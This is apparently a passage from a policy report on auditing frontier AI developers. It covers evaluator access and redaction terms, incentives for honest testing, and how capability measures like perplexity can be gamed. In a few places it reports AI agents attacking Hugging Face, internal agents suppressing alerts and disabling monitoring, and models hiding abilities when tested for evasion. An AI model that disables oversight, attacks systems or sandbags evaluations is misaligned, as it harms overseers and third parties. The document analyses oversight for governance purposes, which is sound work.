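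Suppose a developer ran 50 safety tests, deleted the 10 worst results and gave the auditor a log of the other 40. At level 1, the auditor would probably accept the log as complete. At level 2, it could ask the engineers how many tests they had run and compare the log with the company's computing records, but a developer that also falsified those records could still deceive it. At level 3, the auditor would need records that the developer could not easily alter. At level 4, it would collect those records continuously, so the developer could not move tests to a week when no one was monitoring.

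Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the baseline for frontier developers. A governance body could adopt that baseline now, but it should not let a developer advertise a level 1 audit as proof that it was honest. Level 2 makes more sense for claims about how a company behaves, since an auditor can't judge managers from a test of one model.

The levels grade the evidence the auditor saw, but the public may still see only one sentence about a thorough audit. Anyone relying on the result also needs to know the exact claim, what the auditor asked for and didn't get, what the developer removed from the report, and whether the auditors disagreed among themselves. A governance body therefore has to set publication terms separately from access terms.

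### A pilot that companies could leave silently

In early 2026, METR ran a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the process:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
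2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report on the industry, which no company had the right to approve.

METR called the last term a meaningful improvement because companies had to approve some of its earlier reports. The companies received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits to improve accuracy or add information. The exercise also covered whole companies and was not tied to a product launch, so METR could look at models that customers had never seen.

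But METR also let each company leave silently, for any reason, until the company had approved the use of its non-public information. All four named companies stayed. Readers can't know whether a fifth joined and left, because a company that left after seeing an uncomfortable draft looks the same to them as one that never agreed to take part. If six companies join such an exercise and the two with the worst problems leave, the public report describes only the four good ones and makes the industry look better than it is.

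A silent exit option can also affect what evaluators write about the companies that stay. An evaluator who insists on keeping a harsh sentence in a report may lose the company's data and the weeks of work based on it, and nobody outside will know why. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships influenced both the exit option and its fairly high bar for contesting redactions. The option may still have been a reasonable concession for a first attempt, since METR could not make any company take part.

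Companies could remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admitted that this judgment was subjective and that it had not noted the removal of some interesting supporting details.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it held back some unflattering claims when they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". A careful evaluator should leave out claims it can't defend, but applying that standard only to criticism can mislead readers. If an evaluator has five weak observations in a company's favor and five against, and drops three of the unfavorable ones, readers see a five-to-two balance that the evidence doesn't support. An evaluator can avoid this by applying the same standard to praise, or by listing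 all the weaker observations in an appendix.

METR stands by its conclusions, and readers know about these compromises only because METR disclosed them. It also wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. A governance body should give evaluators the same access and freedom to publish without approval, but it should not allow a silent exit.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

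In a separate assessment at Anthropic from August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The METR team that received employee-like access in October has six members, and Anthropic gave them equipment and workspace, EconoTimes reported. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

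In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Its protocols also cover a secure workplace, conversations with employees, disputes and conflicts of interest.

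Apollo Research published its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce published its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these terms with those of METR's two completed projects.

| | Frontier Risk Report | METR's research assessment at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | One-month assessment window | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
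| Subject | Risks from agents used inside four companies | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Top internal models and company information | Internal scores, training data and interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Training, tests and internal use, within set rules | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
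| Control of the text | No company approval of the industry report | METR controls its conclusions | Apollo publishes independently | Transluce has editorial control |
| What the company may take out | Non-public information about itself | Any non-public information | Confidential information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | Redactions METR judged highly relevant | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | The conditions and limitations of its work | Refused requests, and their effect on its conclusions |

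The assessments require very different amounts of work. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, while Apollo's could take about 100 if all six people work on it full-time. Apollo will examine whether training encourages models to undermine control, whether tests can bring out this behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce has a narrower task and only six weeks to complete it, including the year-end holidays.

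None of these agreements lets a company block the whole report, a power Anthropic had over METR's October review of misalignment risks. OpenAI also named its assessors before most of the work began, so neither side could easily abandon a project unnoticed.

OpenAI can still affect what the public learns. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about such models. If METR had accepted this rule at Anthropic, it could not have published an estimate that included unreleased models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on them, but it is part of the organization under review.

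OpenAI must also approve each Transluce evaluator, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer has good reason to check people before letting them into its offices. But it can also use this power to keep out a known critic, so a governance body should require the developer to explain any refusal in writing.

One of Transluce's terms with OpenAI is worth copying in every evaluation agreement. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and although OpenAI decides whether to grant it, Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to refuse access only when it can defend the refusal publicly.

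### Did OpenAI give employee-level access?

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, a participant, confirms that access under its own agreement is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Its account is persuasive because it has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

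An employee can usually open a document without explaining why. Transluce has to ask OpenAI for anything outside the agreed list, so OpenAI learns what Transluce is investigating and can refuse. Transluce also can't follow an unexpected lead if it doesn't know that the relevant document exists.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot because OpenAI chose credible partners and acted voluntarily, but argues that it falls short of Altman's September pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord asks for outside evaluation but does not require employee-level access, so OpenAI could have met the accord and still broken the pledge.

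There are sensible reasons to start with less. OpenAI's terms emphasize security and confidentiality, and a company that has never hosted outside evaluators may want to test its procedures before opening more systems to them. OpenAI calls this a first phase and has agreed with Transluce that they intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. But these reasons don't explain why Transluce can't publish even a general conclusion about an internal-only model.

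A governance body can prevent this kind of dispute by defining the term. It could require that an evaluator get the same default access as a named group of staff, such as the safety researchers who prepare the developer's risk report, and that the developer list any exceptions before the evaluation starts. Readers could then check the promise of access against the list.

### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

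METR's work at Anthropic shows what deep access can uncover and how much of that can stay hidden. The work concerned a number that has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic reaches it if its models' capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Whether the company reports a figure just below or just above two therefore matters a great deal.

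According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw a private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa writes that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

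If an estimate is 1.97 with a standard error of 0.2, and errors are equally likely in either direction, there is about a 44% chance that the true figure is above two. Anthropic believed its estimate was more likely too high, which lowers the chance. The public wording was still misleading because it included the fact that the estimate was below two but left out how close it was, and nobody without the private version could have noticed.

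METR then made its own estimate, published on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on tasks with clear goals about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which come from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores.

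| Calculation | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, including other evidence | About 2 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might understate its models, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR also guessed, with high uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Brinsa, METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

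The published calculations alone are compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling. METR's judgment also relied on evidence that readers can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Mowshowitz notes that the missing material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, and Cotra notes that it included METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. A policymaker would need both to decide how urgently to act.

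METR made good use of its right to disclose the redactions. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. It also disclosed that the team was not unanimous. News reports tend to omit such details. AP (2026) opened with the finding that Anthropic was developing AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before, a shorter and broader claim than METR's.

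Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. She concluded from the public version that Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold. She also tested whether a doubling was consistent with what Anthropic's staff reported about their own work. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve by more than a factor of two to double the total. If compute provided half of the earlier progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast.
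2. Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and only the first increases, the increase in work has to be the square of the increase in results. For methods to improve two to three times as fast, researchers would need to get four to nine times as much done.
3. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the necessary increase might now be about tenfold.

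In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This agrees with Cotra's figure, but the agreement is weak evidence. Different assumptions would have produced quite different answers, and METR itself treated the polls, in which staff voted with emoji reactions, as very loose evidence. An outsider can do little more with a heavily redacted report than check that its published parts fit together.

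By early November, Anthropic had written in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra. The situation may have changed since August, so the filing doesn't prove the earlier statement wrong. But investors received a clearer warning than readers of the August safety report.

### Confidentiality, security and public proof

METR reports that Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The company has a reasonable argument. If METR had published how Anthropic made its research faster, rivals could have copied the method and sped up a race that many safety researchers want to slow. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on these grounds.

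Deletions made for this reason also protect Anthropic's profits, and an outsider can't tell which motive explains a particular deletion. The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, so neither METR nor Anthropic had to separate the two motives. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

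Security also limits who can hold such information. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to get internal data through a service it had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator with secrets from several developers would be an even more attractive target, particularly for a government that wanted all of them at once.

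Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the evidence on their own premises and equipment, as Anthropic does with METR's embedded team. But the developer could then watch which files the evaluators open. A governance body could let the developer's security staff keep access logs but bar them from sharing the logs with the managers under review, except to investigate a suspected leak.

Evaluators can also inform readers without revealing a secret by publishing a ratio instead of the two quantities behind it, a range instead of an exact figure, or a statement of which conclusion the hidden evidence supports. For instance, METR could report that a redacted measure had roughly doubled without naming the measure. Even this may reveal too much when few measures fit the description. METR wrote that it could not always describe a redaction clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to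 remove.

Another option is to publish the evidence once it is no longer valuable to competitors. This works for a training method that everybody will know in a year, but it works badly for warnings about fast progress, because a company could develop at least one new generation of models before readers learned about the previous one.

The best option for the most sensitive evidence is a second reader with legal authority. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report but wants Congress to see the full version, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that it subpoena Anthropic. A standing duty to send the complete report to a regulator would be faster and less political than a subpoena. Officials could compare the public and private versions, and could ask a second evaluator to examine the same evidence. The regulator would need strong security, and the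 public would have to trust it as well as the evaluator. But a problem would go unreported only if the evaluator and the regulator, which have different interests, both missed or hid it.

### Minimum terms for access and publication

These terms would fit either a law or a voluntary agreement, except that the sixth needs a regulator with legal powers.

| Term | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. The parties announce the assessment when it begins, and announce any withdrawal within a week | A company leaving quietly after a bad finding |
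| 2. The evaluator gets default access to a published list of systems and records, and reports every refused request | A company steering the evaluator away from a problem |
| 3. The company can reject an individual evaluator only for a written reason of security or conflict of interest | The exclusion of known critics |
| 4. The company has 14 days to check a draft for errors and secrets, and can't veto the report | Publication only after the model is on sale |
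| 5. The company can redact only for listed reasons, and the evaluator marks each redaction and its reason | The removal of embarrassing facts because they are "non-public" |
| 6. The regulator gets the full report and can overrule a redaction | A company deciding alone what the public can't know |
| 7. The evaluator states whether the published evidence would support each conclusion without the hidden evidence | Readers mistaking a trusted judgment for public proof |
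| 8. The evaluator compares the company's public claims with its private versions and reports important differences | A confident public summary of a doubtful internal finding |
| 9. The evaluator can publish its conclusions about models used only internally | A company keeping its most capable models out of every public report |
| 10. The evaluator publishes its review of the original report, even if the company then corrects it | A company erasing the record of a poor first attempt |

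METR has already followed the tenth term. After criticizing the February risk report, it published its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and advised readers to refer to the original. Companies should get credit for correcting mistakes, but if only the corrected version remained available, a developer could submit weak work and rely on the evaluator to improve it.

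The fourth term needs an exception. If an evaluator finds a way around a safeguard, publishing the method before the developer has fixed the weakness would help attackers. The regulator could allow a longer delay for the technical details, with a fixed end date, while the evaluator publishes that it found a serious weakness. Without the end date, a developer that never fixed the problem could keep the details secret forever.

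Developers will object that staff may write less openly if every internal document can reach a regulator. This is a real problem, especially for rough estimates like the one in Anthropic's private report, which are useful because they include doubts. The regulator can reduce it by promising not to penalize honest uncertainty in internal drafts, and by concentrating on cases where the public claim omits the uncertainty. A company that publishes its doubts would then have little to fear from a regulator comparing its internal documents with its public claims.

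If a governance body can get only a few of these terms at first, it should start with the announcement, the list of refused requests and the comparison of public and private claims. These terms place little burden on the developer and reveal no trade secrets. If the comparison had been in place, METR could have reported, soon after seeing Anthropic's private August estimate, that the company considered a more than twofold acceleration plausible, without publishing the underlying figures.

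## Attaching rewards and penalties to verified results

Even when an evaluator has full access and the right to publish, its report may not change a developer's behavior if nobody acts on it. Customers, insurers and officials decide how a verified result benefits or hurts the developer. They can do harm by rewarding reassuring results, because this gives the developer a reason not to look for worrying ones.

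### Why a developer may prefer not to look

In an invented example, a developer has to decide how hard to test a new model. Thorough testing costs 1 and finds trouble 30% of the time. Light testing costs 0.2 and finds it 5% of the time. If the developer declares trouble, it pays 10 in delay, extra safeguards and lost sales. The expected costs are:

- thorough testing: 1 + 0.30 × 10 = 4.0
- light testing: 0.2 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.7

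Light testing is cheaper by 3.3, but only 0.8 of that is money saved on tests. The other 2.5 comes from not finding out.

Now suppose a regulator imposes a fine F for trouble the developer missed, and detects such trouble with probability q. If thorough testing finds everything, light testing misses trouble in 25% of models, and its expected cost rises to 0.7 + 0.25qF. That is more than 4.0 only if qF exceeds 13.2. A regulator that detects one in five missed problems would have to set the fine above 66.

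If declaring trouble costs a developer only 4, thorough testing costs 2.2 and light testing costs 0.4. At the same detection rate, the fine then only has to exceed 36.

| Cost of declaring trouble | Fine needed if q = 0.1 | Fine needed if q = 0.2 | Fine needed if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 132 | 66 | 26.4 |
| 4 | 72 | 36 | 14.4 |

With D for the cost of declaring trouble, the condition is

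qF > D + 3.2.

The 3.2 is the extra cost of thorough testing, 0.8, divided by the extra share of models in which it finds trouble, 0.25. If a governance body reduces D by one unit, the necessary expected fine also falls by one unit. Subsidizing the tests helps less, because even if thorough testing cost the developer no more than light testing, the fine would still have to exceed 50 at q = 0.2.

A fine of 50 is also where a developer that has already found a problem would rather report it than hide it. With a fine of 60, the company would report everything it found but still choose not to look very hard for problems.

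Laws that punish only lies make this worse, because a company that tested lightly doesn't know that its statement is false. The FRONTIER Act's rule on new-model reports has this weakness, but under California's SB 53, a court might decide that light testing was unreasonable and reject the good-faith defense.

The regulator can avoid most of the problem by fining developers for skipping tests instead of for failing to find dangers. An auditor can see from test logs what a developer did, so might catch light testing 80% of the time, and the fine would apply whether or not the model turned out to be dangerous. In the example, any fine above about 4.1 would be enough. This works only if the developer and the regulator have agreed beforehand on what counts as thorough, which is another reason to have developers file their test plans.

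Most real fines look small beside these figures. Suppose a new model adds 5% to the sales of a company that earns $50 billion a year. A month's delay would cost about $200 million in sales. At q = 0.2, a fine for missed trouble would have to exceed $1 billion to outweigh that loss. California's maximum fine is $1 million, and New York's is $3 million for repeat violations. Only the EU's AI Act allows a fine that large. Its maximum is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for this company would be $1.5 billion.

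The example is too pessimistic in that it leaves out developers' own reasons to test, though those reasons are weakest when the danger is mainly to other people.

### Making honest bad news cheaper

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that about 700 of the company's AI agents attacked the platform for two and a half days. Bonta sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules, not SB 53.

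According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If a court confirms this, penalizing OpenAI for the incidents it didn't disclose publicly would show every developer that hiding incidents is expensive.

The suit also uses OpenAI's candor against it. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cites two of the company's publications. In one, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. In the other, it found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A regulator would want every developer to publish findings like these. If they mainly serve as evidence against the developer, lawyers will advise other companies to write less.

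Bonta has a fair reason to cite them, because the complaint alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, and what the company knew is relevant to that claim. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has published detailed reports since the attack. A court could protect candor by defining the offense as making a promise that contradicts what the company knows, and by giving the company credit for whatever it disclosed before anyone asked.

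The possible penalties range widely. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 54 undisclosed incidents as one violation each, the total would be only $270,000. But the court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. Those profits could be worth far more.

Environmental regulators have a standard way of rewarding companies that report their own violations. Under the Audit Policy that the US Environmental Protection Agency revised in 2000, a company could avoid the punitive part of a fine if it found a violation through its own audits, disclosed it within 21 days and fixed it promptly. The agency could still recover whatever the company had saved by breaking the rule. The policy excluded repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

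An AI regulator could adopt the same terms for problems that a developer finds and reports before release. It could also promise a decision within a fixed number of days, since much of the burden of reporting a problem may be the wait. For problems that a developer knew about and hid, the regulator should charge more than the full fine.

A lower penalty for declaring trouble can leave fewer dangerous models in use, despite the objection that leniency lets them through. In the example, suppose the fine is 40 and q is 0.2. If the penalty for declaring trouble is 10, the developer tests lightly, and 25 models in every 100 reach the public with undiscovered trouble. If the penalty is 4, the developer tests thoroughly, finds all 30 troubled models, and releases them under conditions set by the regulator. If those conditions fail one time in ten, only three models are dangerous in use. The lenient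 rule does worse only if the conditions fail more than 83% of the time.

That calculation treats every kind of trouble as equally bad, but one model that helped somebody start a pandemic could outweigh dozens of lesser failures. A regulator therefore has to be careful about which costs it cuts. Suppose the cost of 10 consists of 4 for safeguards, 3 for waiting, 2 for fines and lawsuits, and 1 for bad publicity. The regulator can remove most of the cost of waiting, legal penalties and publicity without exposing anyone to danger, but it should leave the cost of safeguards in place. For the gravest risks, a government tester should do the thorough testing so that it doesn't depend on the developer's choice.

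Leniency for self-reported problems could also make developers less careful about preventing them. The EPA's exclusion of repeat violations is a sensible remedy. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would get leniency for finding and reporting a weakness, but not if it left that weakness in the next model.

### Which rewards are available

A governance body can offer a developer several things in return for verified claims.

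| Lever | What the developer could gain | How far it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | Public contracts | Governments buy AI in large amounts, and researchers have proposed making audits a condition |
| Insurance terms | Cover, or a lower premium | Some insurers exclude AI-related harm |
| Liability protection | Smaller risk from lawsuits | The FRONTIER Act would protect assessors |
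| Permission to release | An earlier or wider launch | The EU can restrict or withdraw a model, and the United States has used export controls |
| Lighter inspection | Fewer repeated tests | The EU Code waives outside evaluation for some models |
| Public rankings | A better reputation | An index grades nine companies twice a year |
| Avoiding fines | Money | In force in California and the EU, and from January 2027 in New York |

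Rewards can work better than fines because they apply every time, whether or not anyone detects a failure. In the example, a contract worth 5 to any developer that tests thoroughly would be enough incentive on its own, since thorough testing costs only 3.3 more. If the buyer instead gave the contract only to developers that declared no trouble, the cost of declaring trouble would rise from 10 to 15, and the necessary fine from 66 to 91. Buyers should therefore reward verified testing, whatever the tests find.

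Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for health and defense. Governments can do this without a new regulator, starting with the next contract, but it puts little pressure on a developer that earns most of its money from other customers.

A public buyer may also want something other than safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. Although the dispute was about permitted uses rather than the truth of Anthropic's safety claims, it shows that a developer can lose government business by keeping a restriction. An office that doesn't need the product should set the safety terms, so that the agency that wants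 it can't waive them.

Insurance can add a private check. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require AI companies to carry explicit cover for AI-related risks when they bid for public contracts. They also want governments to approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude such risks, so that companies know whether they are covered. An insurer that has to pay for losses would want evidence before setting a price.

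Lower insurance premiums alone would not pay for a deep audit, however. Suppose a policy covers $100 million of losses, and a $5 million audit lets the insurer lower its estimate of the yearly chance of a full loss from 2% to 1%. The expected yearly loss falls by $1 million, so the insurer can cut the premium by about that much. The policy would have to cover at least $500 million for a year's savings to pay for the audit.

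Insurers can also make developers afraid to look for problems if declaring one raises the premium. But a clause that cancels cover when a developer hides a known problem encourages disclosure, and losing cover could cost a company far more than a fine would.

Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices and victims keep their right to compensation. A legislature could extend this idea to developers, for example by exempting a company from punitive damages if an outsider had verified the claim at issue. Victims could still recover their losses. The protection should lapse if the developer changed the safeguards or withheld evidence, because otherwise a company would benefit most from an audit that missed something.

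Permission to release is probably the most valuable reward, since a developer can earn little from a model it isn't allowed to sell. But developers will invest in proving a model is safe only if they know what evidence the government will accept. After the export controls on Anthropic's models in June, similar restrictions applied to OpenAI's Sol model, according to the Future of Life Institute. A published test for lifting such restrictions would have given both companies a specific standard to meet.

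The EU Code already allows lighter inspection by exempting models no riskier than earlier ones from outside evaluation. A regulator could also repeat fewer of a company's routine tests after several clean years. It should keep repeating the tests used to decide whether a model is safe to release, because otherwise a company could build up a good record and use it to avoid scrutiny when it had something to hide.

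The White House Accord calls for independent audits of its signatories but sets no penalty for skipping them. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. Such a board could at least recommend which companies should keep access to federal contracts.

### What happens to a measure once rewards depend on it

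A regulator that hands out permissions or contracts needs something to measure. But once people have a stake in a measure, they change their behavior to improve the number, and it stops tracking what it used to. Economists call this Goodhart's law. A proposal from OpenAI in November 2026 shows how this could happen to one of the better measures of AI progress.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how intelligent their models become, with safeguards required before each increase. A developer would earn the right to build a stronger model by showing that it could control that model.

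OpenAI's chief scientist had already suggested what to measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model reads text in tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

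loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. Better models have lower perplexity.

Developers take this measurement after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge amount of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practices tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds.

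Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would not account for. OpenAI published its own scores going back to GPT-3.5, although competitors can use them to see how advanced its models are. Pachocki judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage.

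Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own scores, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarized these drawbacks in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

Loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared four OpenAI models on a broad capability score that Anthropic calculates.

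| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

Kaplan next objects that a developer could get around the limit while giving up almost nothing, by changing its training so that the loss looks worse but the model stays as strong. Developers have an incentive to raise their scores on ordinary benchmarks, but under this limit they would want to look less advanced than they are, as with tests of dangerous capabilities.

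One way to do this is to change only how text is divided into tokens. If a model needs 600 bits of information to predict a passage split into 250 tokens, it needs 2.4 bits per token, a perplexity of about 5.3. A model that needs the same 600 bits but splits the passage into 200 longer tokens needs 3 bits per token, a perplexity of 8. The second figure looks much worse, but both models predict the passage equally well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz warns that differences in tokens, data and training make scores hard to compare across companies. Some readers also suspect that OpenAI's graph doesn't correct for the company's change of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

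Finally, a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, much as the multitask model predicts when an employer measures only one task. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica notes Anthropic's warning that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

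Anthropic competes with OpenAI and would gain from limits that suit its own models, but OpenAI's data support the first objection. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the scores show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Judged by a limit based on these scores, models would have seemed to make hardly any progress while they were improving enormously. Pachocki proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity, so the objections apply mainly to using perplexity alone.

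Kaplan would add three measures: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Developers could manipulate these too. A company can test a model without drawing out its full capability, and a model that recognizes it is being tested for evasion may hide its ability. Anthropic's August estimate of how much AI had sped up its research was just under the relevant threshold.

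To make manipulation harder, a governance body can have an outside party keep the test text secret and report bits per character, which removes the advantage of changing how text is split into tokens. It can require safeguards as soon as any one of several measures crosses its limit, so that a developer would have to suppress every measure to avoid them. It can also collect scores for a year or two before anything depends on them. A sudden worsening after the rule takes effect would then look suspicious, as would a large gain in capability with no change in loss.

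Definitions also need protection from gaming. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider a limit on the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel projects to escape it, and they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. A definition that counted everything an AI company does would be the hardest to evade, but it would discourage safety research, so they accept some complexity to exempt that research. A regulator that sets limits will face the same tradeoff between preventing evasion and leaving room for useful work.

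### What a public ranking rewards

Without legal powers or developers' consent, anyone can publish a ranking of AI developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies until June 3, mostly from public documents. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, and five replied.

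Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators. The experts could give each indicator as much weight as they liked. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (A+ is 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
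| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The index's text also gives OpenAI's 2.28 as a C+. The discrepancy doesn't matter to a general reader, but it would matter a great deal if a contract required a C+.

In the index, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F for risk assessment largely because they had published little for the experts to assess. Grossman and Milgrom's buyers would treat a seller who leaves the label blank the same way. Such grading gives companies a good reason to disclose more.

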